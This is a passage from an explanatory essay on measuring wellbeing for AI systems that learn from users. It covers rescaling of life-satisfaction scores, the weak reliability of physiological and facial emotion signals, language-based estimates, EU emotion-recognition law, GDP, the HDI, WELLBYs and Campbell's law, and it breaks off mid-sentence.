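Suppose the user moves to a new home and rates her satisfaction 8, then rates it 6 a year later although her circumstances haven't changed. The scores don't show whether she has adapted or rescaled. If she has adapted, much of the benefit has worn off, and the assistant might help her look for something else. If she has rescaled, she is using the scale differently but is as satisfied as ever, and she needs no help.

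Prati and Senik try to use people's memories to estimate rescaling. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average on the ladder from 0 to 10. In 1964 a new sample rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. If they remembered correctly, lives rated 6.58 on the 1959 scale were rated only 5.92 on the 1964 scale.

Memory is also biased. Prati and Senik estimated this bias by asking 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how things had been. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points too low. Adding 0.12 to the remembered figure raises it to 6.04, so on the 1964 scale life had improved by 0.77 points in five years, while the reported averages had risen by only 0.23.

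The reported averages show no clear trend up to 2008, but with the same correction the figure roughly doubles if the whole scale moved upward, and rises to about two and a half times its 1959 level if the scale stretched from a fixed bottom. National income per person nearly tripled over the same period.

The correction can also lower scores. Ukrainians reported about the same life evaluations in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After correction for rescaling, their satisfaction had fallen by almost two points. A learner that relied on the raw average would have concluded, implausibly, that the war had not affected their wellbeing. In German data from the 1980s, having a child was associated with a fall in reported satisfaction but a rise in one version of the corrected measure.

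All of this depends on how people judge their past happiness. Easterlin thought that they remember having less money, apply today's aspirations, and infer that they must have been less happy, without retrieving the old feeling. If so, the low recalled ratings are mistakes, and the correction based on them shows decades of progress that didn't happen.

Prati and Senik assume that memory is off by the same amount however far back people look. They tested this with income brackets and found that people's errors were no larger after two years than after one. This is weak support, because an income bracket is a fact, unlike a feeling. Someone who believes that life keeps getting better may well misjudge how they felt five years ago more than how they felt two weeks ago.

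Their other tests have a similar weakness. In a British sample, life events such as a new job or a new partner explained 10% to 11% of the changes in corrected satisfaction, compared with 3% for ordinary scores. But the corrected change is largely present satisfaction minus remembered satisfaction, and people reported both in the same survey that asked about the events. A woman who thinks her promotion improved her life will report both the promotion and a worse past. Her mood that day would also affect both ratings, so subtracting one from the other would partly cancel it out and reduce the noise even if no rescaling had taken place.

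People say their standards change. When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 42% said it was higher and 20% said it was lower. However, the question gave the example of someone whose ideal income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000, which may have encouraged people to answer "higher".

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for rescaling without relying on people's memories. If the happiness scale has stretched, the same misfortune should take fewer points off people's scores than it used to, just as an object looks shorter when measured with a stretched ruler. Harrison compared the effects of five life events in German surveys from 1991 to 2022, with about 650,000 observations. On average, the effects shrank by about 35%. For example, the drop in life satisfaction after losing a job shrank from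 roughly 0.6 points to 0.3. If stretching explains all of the shrinkage, Germans' satisfaction in recent years was about 50% higher than they reported.

But if each point on the scale now covers a larger change in wellbeing, the measured effect of every event should have shrunk, and the effects of separation and of a partner's death didn't. Harrison replies that the estimates for these events are imprecise. For a partner's death, the range for the change in effect in the last period runs from a fall of more than a third to a rise of about 70%, so it only just includes the average fall of 35%. The true effects may also have changed. For example, unemployment might hurt less than it did in the early 1990s because it carries less stigma or because support is better. Harrison controlled for how common unemployment was and thinks rescaling is the more likely explanation, but can't rule out a change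 in the true effects.

Other tests suggest that rescaling is modest. According to Harrison, studies that adjust scores with written descriptions of other people's lives usually find small effects, and earlier memory studies suggested that rescaling affects about 10% of respondents. In one of those memory studies, from 2022, Prati and Senik themselves found that people recalled their past happiness fairly accurately, and took this as a sign that people's standards had been stable. Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer compared past and remembered satisfaction in the German data and concluded that rescaling couldn't fully explain how people's scores recover after major life events.

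Prati and Senik regard both the raw scores, which assume no rescaling, and their corrected scores, which assume no adaptation, as implausible extremes. They don't claim to have shown that rescaling explains the paradox. The Ukrainian figures make it hard to believe that rescaling never happens, but how much people rescale over ordinary decades is still very uncertain.

A learner can avoid part of the problem by comparing groups on the same date, as the deactivation experiments did, because a general change in standards would affect both groups equally. This fails if the product changes people's standards. Someone who leaves Facebook stops seeing her friends' holidays and promotions, so her idea of the best possible life may become more modest. She would then rate her own life more highly without feeling any better. This might be why leaving Facebook in 2018 raised life satisfaction but not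 momentary mood, though Allcott and colleagues didn't test it.

Questions with a fixed unit leave less room for rescaling. If the assistant asks the user how many mornings last week she dreaded going to work, her idea of the best possible life shouldn't affect the count much, although her idea of what counts as dread might.

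## Bodily signals, facial expressions and language

Rescaling may affect survey answers, but it doesn't affect bodily signals measured in fixed units. A watch, for example, records the time between heartbeats in milliseconds. Devices can also collect these signals without asking the person anything. If the user with the well-paid job gave her assistant access to her watch, camera and microphone, it could look for signs of dread every Monday morning. Such data are useful only if they rise and fall with her feelings and not mainly with other things.

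### Hormones, heartbeats and sleep

Cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, builds up in growing hair, so a few centimetres hold a record of several months. *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health* (Lawes and Eid, 2024) measured it every three months for a year in 726 working-age adults. Cortisol was generally unrelated to their mood, life satisfaction or scores on a broader wellbeing questionnaire, both between people and within the same person over time. *Propensity score matching evaluation of psychological stress and hair cortisol* found a correlation of −0.04 between cortisol and perceived stress among people living with HIV in China. *Hair Cortisol as a Biomarker of Chronic Stress in Community-Dwelling Adults* also found no significant link, and cites a meta-analysis of 72 studies with the same result. This may be because cortisol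 responds only to intense or very frequent stress, and not to milder stress such as an ordinary bad month at work.

Heart rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. It tends to fall when the body is under strain, so some smartwatches turn it into a stress score. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, heart rate variability averaged 63.5 milliseconds on days when people felt stressed and 63.1 on days when they didn't. It averaged 54.5 when they had drunk alcohol, compared with 66.2 otherwise. It was also slightly lower when they felt energised or motivated. If the user's reading dropped suddenly, her assistant would therefore have more reason to suspect alcohol than stress.

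*Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* reports similar results from five studies that followed people over time. Changes in a person's heart rate variability and mood generally correlated below 0.10, so the two shared less than 1% of their variation. The paper suggests that heart rate variability may respond to severe distress but not to ordinary ups and downs. *Prediction of the efficacy of group cognitive behavioral therapy* offers some support, as one measure of variability in its trial correlated at −0.49 with depression scores. But people with faster heartbeats were less depressed in that trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a racing heart is a sign of distress.

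Heart rate rises with pleasant feelings too. In *Heart Rate Variability’s Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, which covers seven days of heart recordings and mood reports, the standardised link with heart rate was 0.14 for pleasant mood and 0.56 for physical activity. Garmin's watches try to allow for movement by pausing the stress score while the wearer is moving, as *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains. Still, *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* describes one study in which the score was related to pleasant moods but not to agitated, unpleasant ones. In another, plain heart rate matched people's reported stress better than the score did.

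A webcam can pick up a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, so an assistant may not need a watch. *Subjective well-being and month-long LF/HF ratio among deskworkers* used this method with 169 people for four weeks. A measure of heart rhythm differed between people who scored high and low on a flourishing scale, but not between people with high and low life satisfaction.

Skin conductance rises as people sweat, and researchers use it as a sign of arousal, or how keyed up someone is. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, report that it can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that it also rises in other emotions. A single correlation with self-reports would therefore not mean much. They found brain activity no more reliable, because patterns that distinguish emotions in one study tend not to recur in the next. Horikawa, Cowen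 and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion*, later predicted dozens of emotions from brain scans of people watching 2,185 videos. This is good evidence that the scans contain information about emotion, but brain scanners can't be used to follow someone through a working week.

Wearables also estimate sleep from movement and pulse. In 2024 research by Anita Lenneis, Anu Realo and colleagues, young adults felt better on days after they thought they had slept well. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a wrist sensor recorded as sleep, was not linked to how they felt the next day. An AI assistant would have learned more about how they felt by asking how they had slept than by reading the sensor's sleep efficiency score.

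### Inferring a feeling from a signal

Even a signal that reliably rises with distress can be a poor sign of it. Barrett and colleagues call the step from a signal to a feeling a reverse inference. To make it, an observer needs to know how often the signal appears without the feeling, and how common the feeling is. If *b* is the share of moments in which someone is distressed, *h* the share of those that a detector catches, and *f* the share of other moments in which it raises a false alarm, then

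share of alarms that are real = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the assistant checks the user's face and pulse at 1,000 moments, and she is distressed in 50 of them. It detects her distress in 35 of those 50 moments (70%). It also wrongly flags distress in 95 of the other 950 (10%), perhaps because she is concentrating, is squinting at a bright window or has just climbed the stairs. Only 35 of its 130 alarms, or 27%, are therefore correct.

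The detector is right at 890 of the 1,000 moments, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 89% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate. If the assistant learned to reduce the number of alarms, most of the alarms it prevented would not have been for distress, and it might learn to interrupt her whenever she concentrated.

### The dispute over faces

Many companies sell software that they claim can read emotions from faces. Barrett and colleagues examined the evidence on whether faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face during only 22% of emotional episodes on average. The intensity of the expression correlated with the intensity of the emotion at 0.31. Most studies didn't report how often people made the same face without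 feeling the emotion, so *f* is largely unknown.

Barrett and colleagues think facial expressions have some meaning, but they conclude that the expressions expected for an emotion are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring what someone feels. For example, a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to signal real happiness. In one study they describe, only 8 of 55 judo fighters produced one after winning, and all 8 were interacting with other people at the time. People can also produce Duchenne smiles on purpose when they aren't happy.

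If the assistant's detector caught only 22% of the user's 50 moments of distress, it would find 11. For even half of its alarms to be real, it could raise false alarms at no more than about 1.2% of the other moments.

Durán and Fernández-Dols, whose earlier analysis supplied Barrett's figures, reached a similar result in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found an average correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of emotion and expression, and concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It pointed out that the association was larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology, and argued that some decisions about which studies to include had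 made it look smaller than it is.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that emotions affect faces, but it means that facial expressions leave 91% of the variation in emotion unexplained, which is too much for an assistant trying to work out how one user feels.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence for the defenders. The researchers collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to short videos, and looked for many more emotions than the usual six. In the United States, the correlation between one viewer's facial expression and how viewers felt on average about the same video was 0.26, and in Japan it was 0.14. When the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers and corrected for sampling error, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

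These are correlations with the average viewer's feelings, so they are better evidence about the video than about the person watching it. A company could use filmed reactions to compare two versions of a product, but not to find out whether a particular user is unhappy. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, which people rarely do when alone with a laptop. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, which sells software for measuring emotional expression.

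Facial expressions also vary by culture. Many were less intense in Japan, and a model trained in one country did worse in the other until the researchers adjusted for this. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, found that spontaneous expressions are broadly similar across cultures but differ in intensity and frequency. A detector with one threshold for everyone would therefore miss more distress in some countries than in others.

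Agreement across cultures about what a facial expression means is only limited evidence of what the person feels. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 kinds of expression had similar meanings to people in different cultures. But Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, warn against confusing how observers respond to a face with how accurately they judge the feeling behind it. For example, people everywhere might agree that a face looks sad when the person is only tired.

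Two studies from 2026 help to show which feelings a camera is likely to miss. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed 148 Korean adults who watched videos alone. The table gives the median results, with expressions on a compressed scale from 0 to about 2:

| Type of video | Strongest reported emotion (0 to 9) | Positive expression | Negative expression |
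|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | Joy, 6.87 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Anxious | Fear or anxiety, 7.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Sad | Sadness, 7.32 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | Joy, 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The sad videos made people very sad, but their faces looked almost the same as during the neutral ones. People who reported more joy also showed more joy on their faces, but for sadness the link was weak or absent. Before the analysis, Choi and colleagues removed seven people whose scores were implausibly high. In cases like these, the software had scored eyebrow shape or makeup as sadness and naturally large eyes as fear. An assistant that watched a user's face every day could repeat the same error each time.

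Some pleasant feelings don't reliably produce smiles. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to describe times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, and analysed their faces as they talked. Smiling was distinctive of eight emotions, such as elation. It was not a significant sign of nine others, including interest and determination. The remaining five, such as admiration, had no specific facial movements. A learner that counted smiles would detect a user's enjoyment when she laughed at a video but miss it when she was absorbed in her work.

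### Voice and written language

Software can measure the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, which change when people are excited or upset, but it is harder to tell from them whether someone is having a good day. *(Not) Hearing Happiness* (Weidman et al., 2020) compared recordings of everyday speech and background sound with people's reports of how happy they felt. Across three studies with about 20,000 people, three kinds of machine learning did little better than chance, and human listeners added nothing useful. Speech models have improved a great deal since then, but they can only help if the recordings contain information about how happy people feel.

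Written language has tracked self-reported wellbeing more closely. *The Value of Social Media Language for the Assessment of Wellbeing* (Sametoğlu et al., 2023) pooled studies that estimated wellbeing from social media posts. The estimates correlated with survey answers at 0.33 for individuals and 0.54 for regions, where differences between individuals average out.

Counting cheerful words is a poor way to estimate a region's wellbeing. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka et al., 2020) compared 1.5 billion tweets with telephone surveys in 1,208 American counties. Word counts gave inconsistent results because people in different places use the same words differently, and removing three very common words noticeably improved the results. Models trained to predict survey scores from language did best, with correlations of up to 0.64.

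People's words are much more informative when they answer a question about their lives. Kjell and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe their wellbeing in their own words, and used a language model to predict their scores on standard scales from these descriptions. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.85, about as high as such scales allow. But the descriptions are still self-reports, and the assistant would have to ask for them.

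A language model can also guess someone's life satisfaction from facts about her. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four models details such as income, health and country for people in a survey of 64,000 across 64 countries. On a ten-point scale, the models' guesses were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. Regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to answers from the same survey. The four models are also much less capable than current ones.

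The pattern of the errors is more worrying than their average size. The errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, the people an assistant most needs to notice. After adjusting for personal circumstances, actual differences between countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' guesses mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and most of the low satisfaction of Ethiopians and Iraqis. They also gave too much weight to education and too little to how free people felt.

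Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarities between words. To test this, they invented research findings, for instance that hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion had opposite effects on life satisfaction, and asked the models about things whose descriptions lay in between. Three of the four models shifted their guesses smoothly from one invented finding to the other. Giving a model real findings from poorly represented countries improved its guesses but didn't close the gap. An assistant that estimated a user's satisfaction this way would report what people like her are supposed to feel.

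### Systems that learn from reactions

Researchers have used bodily signals to train AI systems as well as to measure people. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded the pulses of people driving in a simulator. When someone is alarmed, blood vessels in the fingers narrow and each pulse becomes smaller. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict this response from the view of the road, then rewarded a simulated self-driving car partly for avoiding scenes that would alarm a driver. The car learned faster and crashed less often, because alarm comes before a crash and so gives earlier feedback.

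A driver's alarm is a useful reward signal because almost everything that frightens a driver on the road is dangerous. Alarm would be a poor guide to career decisions because a job interview might frighten a user more than another year in her current job. An assistant trained to keep her calm would therefore discourage her from going to the interview.

A year later, Yuchen Cui and colleagues introduced the EMPATHIC framework, which learns from faces. They filmed people watching a simple driving game and paid them according to a computer player's score, so the researchers knew which outcomes the viewers wanted. A network learned to estimate from the viewers' expressions and head movements how good or bad the latest event had been. The researchers could then use it to infer from a new viewer's reactions which outcomes the computer player should seek.

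More recent work uses brain signals. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can detect a brief response called an error-related potential. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) describes this response as one basis for teaching robots. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain. Using recordings from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot as it picked up a block, they trained a program to predict from each recording whether the robot's action was good.

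Using these judgements directly as a reward made little or no difference, but the robot learned faster when the researchers used them to adjust its estimates of each action's value. The improvement shrank when they deliberately added errors to the judgements, which suggests that it came from the brain signals. However, a near-optimal robot controller, not the person watching, had determined which actions counted as good, so if someone preferred a slower, gentler robot, the program would have learned to treat that person's approval as a sign of error.

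### Can these signals correct self-reports?

Each of these systems had a standard of success separate from the signal: a crash, a payment or a block in the right place. Wellbeing has no such standard. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers looking for an emotion's bodily signature must first decide when the emotion is present, and usually rely on participants' reports to do so. This makes the measures circular. It is hard to see how a stress detector trained to match people's answers could show that those answers are wrong.

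A model fitted to thousands of answers can correct random slips, because an odd answer could stand out from the rest. But it will reproduce any error that people share, such as an extra point that users add to be polite to their assistant.

The correction would also be small. Suppose a survey answer has a reliability of 0.74, like the life satisfaction question that Kapteyn and colleagues tested, and its errors are unrelated to those of the signal. Adding a signal that correlates with people's answers at 0.10 would remove less than 1% of the remaining error variance. Social media language, which correlates at 0.33, would remove about 4%. So even though its readings in milliseconds can't be rescaled, the user's watch could do little to help her assistant tell whether a fall in her life satisfaction from 8 to 6 was adaptation or rescaling.

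Hair cortisol, heart rate variability and facial expressions have no record of reliability comparable to that of thermometers. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched sensations of hot and cold. They later used thermometers to correct those sensations, for example when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. This was justified because thermometers agreed closely with one another and fit simple physical laws. There would be some reason to trust a bodily signal if it predicted later events, such as illness or resignation from a job, among people who had given the same survey answers. That would show that the signal contained information missing from the answers, though not necessarily information about wellbeing.

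Bodily signals, facial expressions and language would not reveal that a contented user's colleagues only pretend to admire her. Her pulse would be steady and her smiles sincere, because her body responds to what she believes.

### Emotion recognition in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or heartbeats. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are legal but count as high-risk, so they are subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Anyone who deploys one must generally tell the people exposed to it. The Act's preamble lists the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and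 limited generalisability as reasons for concern. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings in research on faces.

Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions under the Act, so software that detects a drowsy driver is not emotion recognition. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly and doesn't allow employers to use it to monitor stress or burnout in general. The user's employer therefore could not use her webcam to find out whether she dreads Mondays, even to make her happier. Her own assistant could do so at home, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

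Under the guidelines, the content of a written message is not biometric data, so an assistant that estimates a user's mood from what she types falls outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, although data protection law still applies.

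## Institutional and economic indicators

An AI learner could follow national income, life expectancy or reported loneliness without observing individual users. Governments publish these figures about whole populations and anyone may read them, whereas European law limits what software may infer from one person's face. The statistics take few resources to use, and most countries compile them by shared rules. However, they provide little information about any one person's life, so it matters how they relate to wellbeing.

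### Income as a measure of welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but don't separately count the flour that went into it.

Economists once had a good argument for linking this figure to welfare. Imagine a shopper who spends her money as well as she can. The last pound she spends on each good must then benefit her equally, or she would do better to move money from one good to another. Call that benefit λ. If her consumption of each good changes by a small amount Δ*x*, and *p* is its price, then

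change in her welfare ≈ λ × (*p*₁Δ*x*₁ + *p*₂Δ*x*₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the growth of her consumption at constant prices, so she is better off whenever it is positive.

Adding up welfare across people is harder, because an extra pound benefits some people more than others. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a small pay rise of the same amount adds ten times as much welfare for someone on £10,000 a year as for someone on £100,000. Early economists made such comparisons freely. As the Happier Lives Institute recounts, Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economists could predict behaviour without measuring wellbeing or comparing it between people. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But the winners don't have to pay, so national income can grow while most people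 gain nothing.

The argument also assumes that everything that matters has a price. The user's salary pays for her brother's care. If she resigned to look after him herself, GDP would fall by the value of her output and, until his paid carers found other work, theirs too, even if he preferred her company. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) also object that GDP leaves out unpaid care, and they add that it rises when a country cleans up an oil spill. GDP counts the clean-up as production but doesn't subtract the damage. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from them, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*.

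### Putting a value on free services

Search engines and online maps are free to use, so GDP doesn't count the value people get from them. New international accounting rules will take years to introduce, and according to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), they will still leave much of the value of free digital services out of headline GDP.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the value people get from online services in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a randomly chosen sum of money. For Facebook, they carried out the choices of one participant in 200 to give people a reason to answer honestly. The median value of a month on Facebook was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. For other services,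 the choices were hypothetical, and the median value of a year's use was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps.

Brynjolfsson and other colleagues then proposed GDP-B, which adds such benefits to GDP, and estimated that counting Facebook alone would have raised annual American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI. Users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users.

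These sums correct an omission, but they have the same weaknesses as other evidence from choices. Someone who gives up search engines while her colleagues keep them falls behind at work, so part of the $17,530 may be compensation for being the only one without them. The students in the TikTok experiment demanded money to leave the platform alone but would have paid for everyone to leave together. Adding up the amounts they demanded would show a large gain from TikTok, even though their willingness to pay for a joint exit implies a loss.

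### Capabilities and the Human Development Index

Amartya Sen assesses wellbeing by what people are able to do and be, rather than by their income. He calls the things a person achieves, such as being well nourished, her functionings. Her capability is the range of functionings she could choose from. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Income is a poor guide to capability because people need different amounts of it to do the same things. For example, a wheelchair user may have to spend more than her neighbour to get to work.

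Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play, and argues that governments owe everyone at least a threshold level of each. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list because he thinks people should choose the capabilities through public discussion. Under either version, people can count as deprived even if they have adapted to their deprivation. Capabilities are hard to measure because statistics mostly record what people did, and seldom what else they could have done. A time-use survey would give the same result for a contented recluse and for someone too poor to travel to see her friends.

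The best-known attempt to put these ideas into numbers is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers health, education and income, and converts each to a scale from 0 to 1:

component = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For health, the value is life expectancy, with a minimum of 20 years and a maximum of 85. Education averages two such scores, one for the schooling adults have had and one for the schooling children can expect. For income, UNDP takes the logarithm of national income per person, between $100 and $75,000. It then combines the components with a geometric mean:

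HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A hypothetical country has a life expectancy of 72, an income of $15,000 per person and an education score of 0.65. Its health score is 52 ÷ 65 = 0.80 and its income score is ln(150) ÷ ln(750) = 0.757, so its HDI is 0.733. If life expectancy falls by a year, the health score is multiplied by 51/52. To restore the HDI, the income score must be multiplied by 52/51, which requires an income of about $16,550. In this country's HDI, a year of life expectancy is therefore worth about $1,550 of annual income per person.

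In other countries the exchange rate is very different. The table also gives it for a simple average of the three components, which UNDP used until 2010:

| Country | Income that offsets one lost year, geometric mean | The same, simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Income $1,000, life expectancy 60 | $61 | $107 |
| Income $15,000, life expectancy 72 | $1,550 | $1,610 |
| Income $60,000, life expectancy 82 | $6,630 | $6,430 |

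Most of the gap between countries comes from the logarithm. The geometric mean widens the gap because it rewards improvement in a country's weakest component, which in the poorest country is income. The economist Martin Ravallion objected to these trade-offs between income and life expectancy in 2012. A learner told to raise the HDI in the poorest country would accept a one-year fall in life expectancy in exchange for $62 more income per person, though UNDP doesn't claim that a year of life matters less in a poor country.

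The HDI's weights have no deeper justification. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting "essentially arbitrary", and *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026) explains that designers who start without a theory of what they are adding up usually follow convention. The HDI also moves slowly. The global figure rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*. In the invented country, about eleven weeks of extra life expectancy would raise the HDI by 0.001.

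### A single index or a dashboard

A dashboard reports each indicator separately, so it needs no weights. In 2025, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose 56 members include the United States and Canada, published guidelines for building one. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development research institute, the guidelines divide wellbeing into ten dimensions, from health and housing to social connections and subjective wellbeing, and suggest indicators that each country can adapt.

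The UN's expert group proposed a global dashboard of 31 indicators in May 2026, including life satisfaction, healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care, and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. The group concedes that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. It also recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. One option was to start from household income, adjust it for inequality, and reduce it where health or the environment falls short. For most of those reductions, nobody has yet estimated weights that reflect what people want.

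The United Nations (2026) reports that governments also disagree: some want no headline number, some want several and others want a single index. In November, the UN was preparing for negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) describes Britain's compromise, which is to publish 59 measures once a year and seven headline measures every quarter.

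An AI learner can use either a single number that contains someone else's value judgements or a list of indicators with no rule for resolving conflicts between goals. Separate averages also don't show whether problems overlap. If 10% of people are poor, 10% are ill and 10% are lonely, these could be the same people or three different groups. The Global Multidimensional Poverty Index captures overlap by counting how many deprivations fall on the same household. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, want to extend it to richer countries. Both the single number and the list are also slow to reflect changes, because several of the 31 indicators are published two to four years late.

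### QALYs and WELLBYs

Officials choosing between funding a hip operation and a park need a common unit to compare the benefits. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Raising someone's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years yields one QALY. The weights usually come from the public, who say, for example, how many years of life they would give up to avoid a described condition.

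One objection is that healthy people are poor judges of illness. Staff at the Happier Lives Institute argue that the public underestimates how bad depression is, so treatments for it look less valuable than they are. Disability campaigners object that extending the life of someone with a lasting disability yields fewer QALYs than extending the life of someone without one. QALYs also cover only health, so if the user moved home, saw her friends every week and stopped dreading Mondays, but her health didn't change, she would gain none.

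The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is meant to cover all aspects of wellbeing. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. In 2021 the British Treasury allowed its use in appraising public spending and recommended a value of £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The bottom of the range is based on the Treasury's value for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and the top on estimates of how income affects life satisfaction.

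This makes it possible to put a monetary value on the effect found in the 2018 Facebook experiment, in which four weeks off Facebook raised life satisfaction by 0.12 SD. If one SD is two points and the gain lasted all four weeks, each person gained 0.24 × 4/52, or about 0.018 WELLBYs, worth £240. GDP-B would record the same four weeks as a loss of roughly $40. An official using both methods would get opposite answers about whether Facebook is good for its users, because GDP-B relies on payments and WELLBYs rely on survey answers.

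Every doubt about whether people's scores are comparable applies to WELLBYs too. They also require a neutral point, the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and nobody knows where that point is. The Happier Lives Institute counts an extra year at 7 out of 10 as seven WELLBYs, which assumes that the neutral point is 0. If the neutral point is 2, the year is worth five WELLBYs, and saving lives becomes less valuable relative to improving them.

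Adding up WELLBYs also treats a point as equally valuable whoever gets it, and most people seem to disagree. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults to choose between a policy that gave everyone the same quality of life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. Participants knew the policy would affect them, but not whether they would gain or lose. Among those who could decide, 87% were averse to inequality in outcomes that didn't involve death, and this was unrelated to their politics. The typical participant treated a step down as about four times as bad as a step up was good. By that standard, an update to an assistant that helps three users for every one it harms by the same amount would be a mistake, even though it would raise the average.

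The researchers then asked what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as Britain's actual distribution, which had a mean of 7.45. The answer ranged from 5.69 to 6.99, depending on the method. The lower figures are doubtful because some of the choices involved risks as small as one in a million, which people tend to overweight. A standard correction for this reduced the gap between the mean and the equal level to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. The choices were also hypothetical, and they concern fairness as much as wellbeing. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the public wants a system to maximise average satisfaction.

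### When officials have targets to meet

In the 1970s the American social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people use a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law.

Police forces in England and Wales had targets for reducing crime, and their own officers decided what to record. Statisticians could check the records against a separate survey that asks households which crimes they have experienced. Between 2006–07 and 2011–12, comparable crimes fell by 17% in the survey but by 33% in police records. Inspectors later estimated that forces were failing to record about one in five crimes reported to them. In 2014 a parliamentary committee concluded that targets had encouraged misrecording, and the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the figures.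 Targets may not explain the whole gap, since independent audits of police records had also lapsed.

The survey exposed the problem because nobody's career depended on its results. A learner that relied on police records alone would have concluded its favoured policies were twice as effective as they were.

### Flourishing metrics for AI

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI systems by their effect on six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine surveys with administrative records, such as data on healthcare use and staff absence. Their summary measure is

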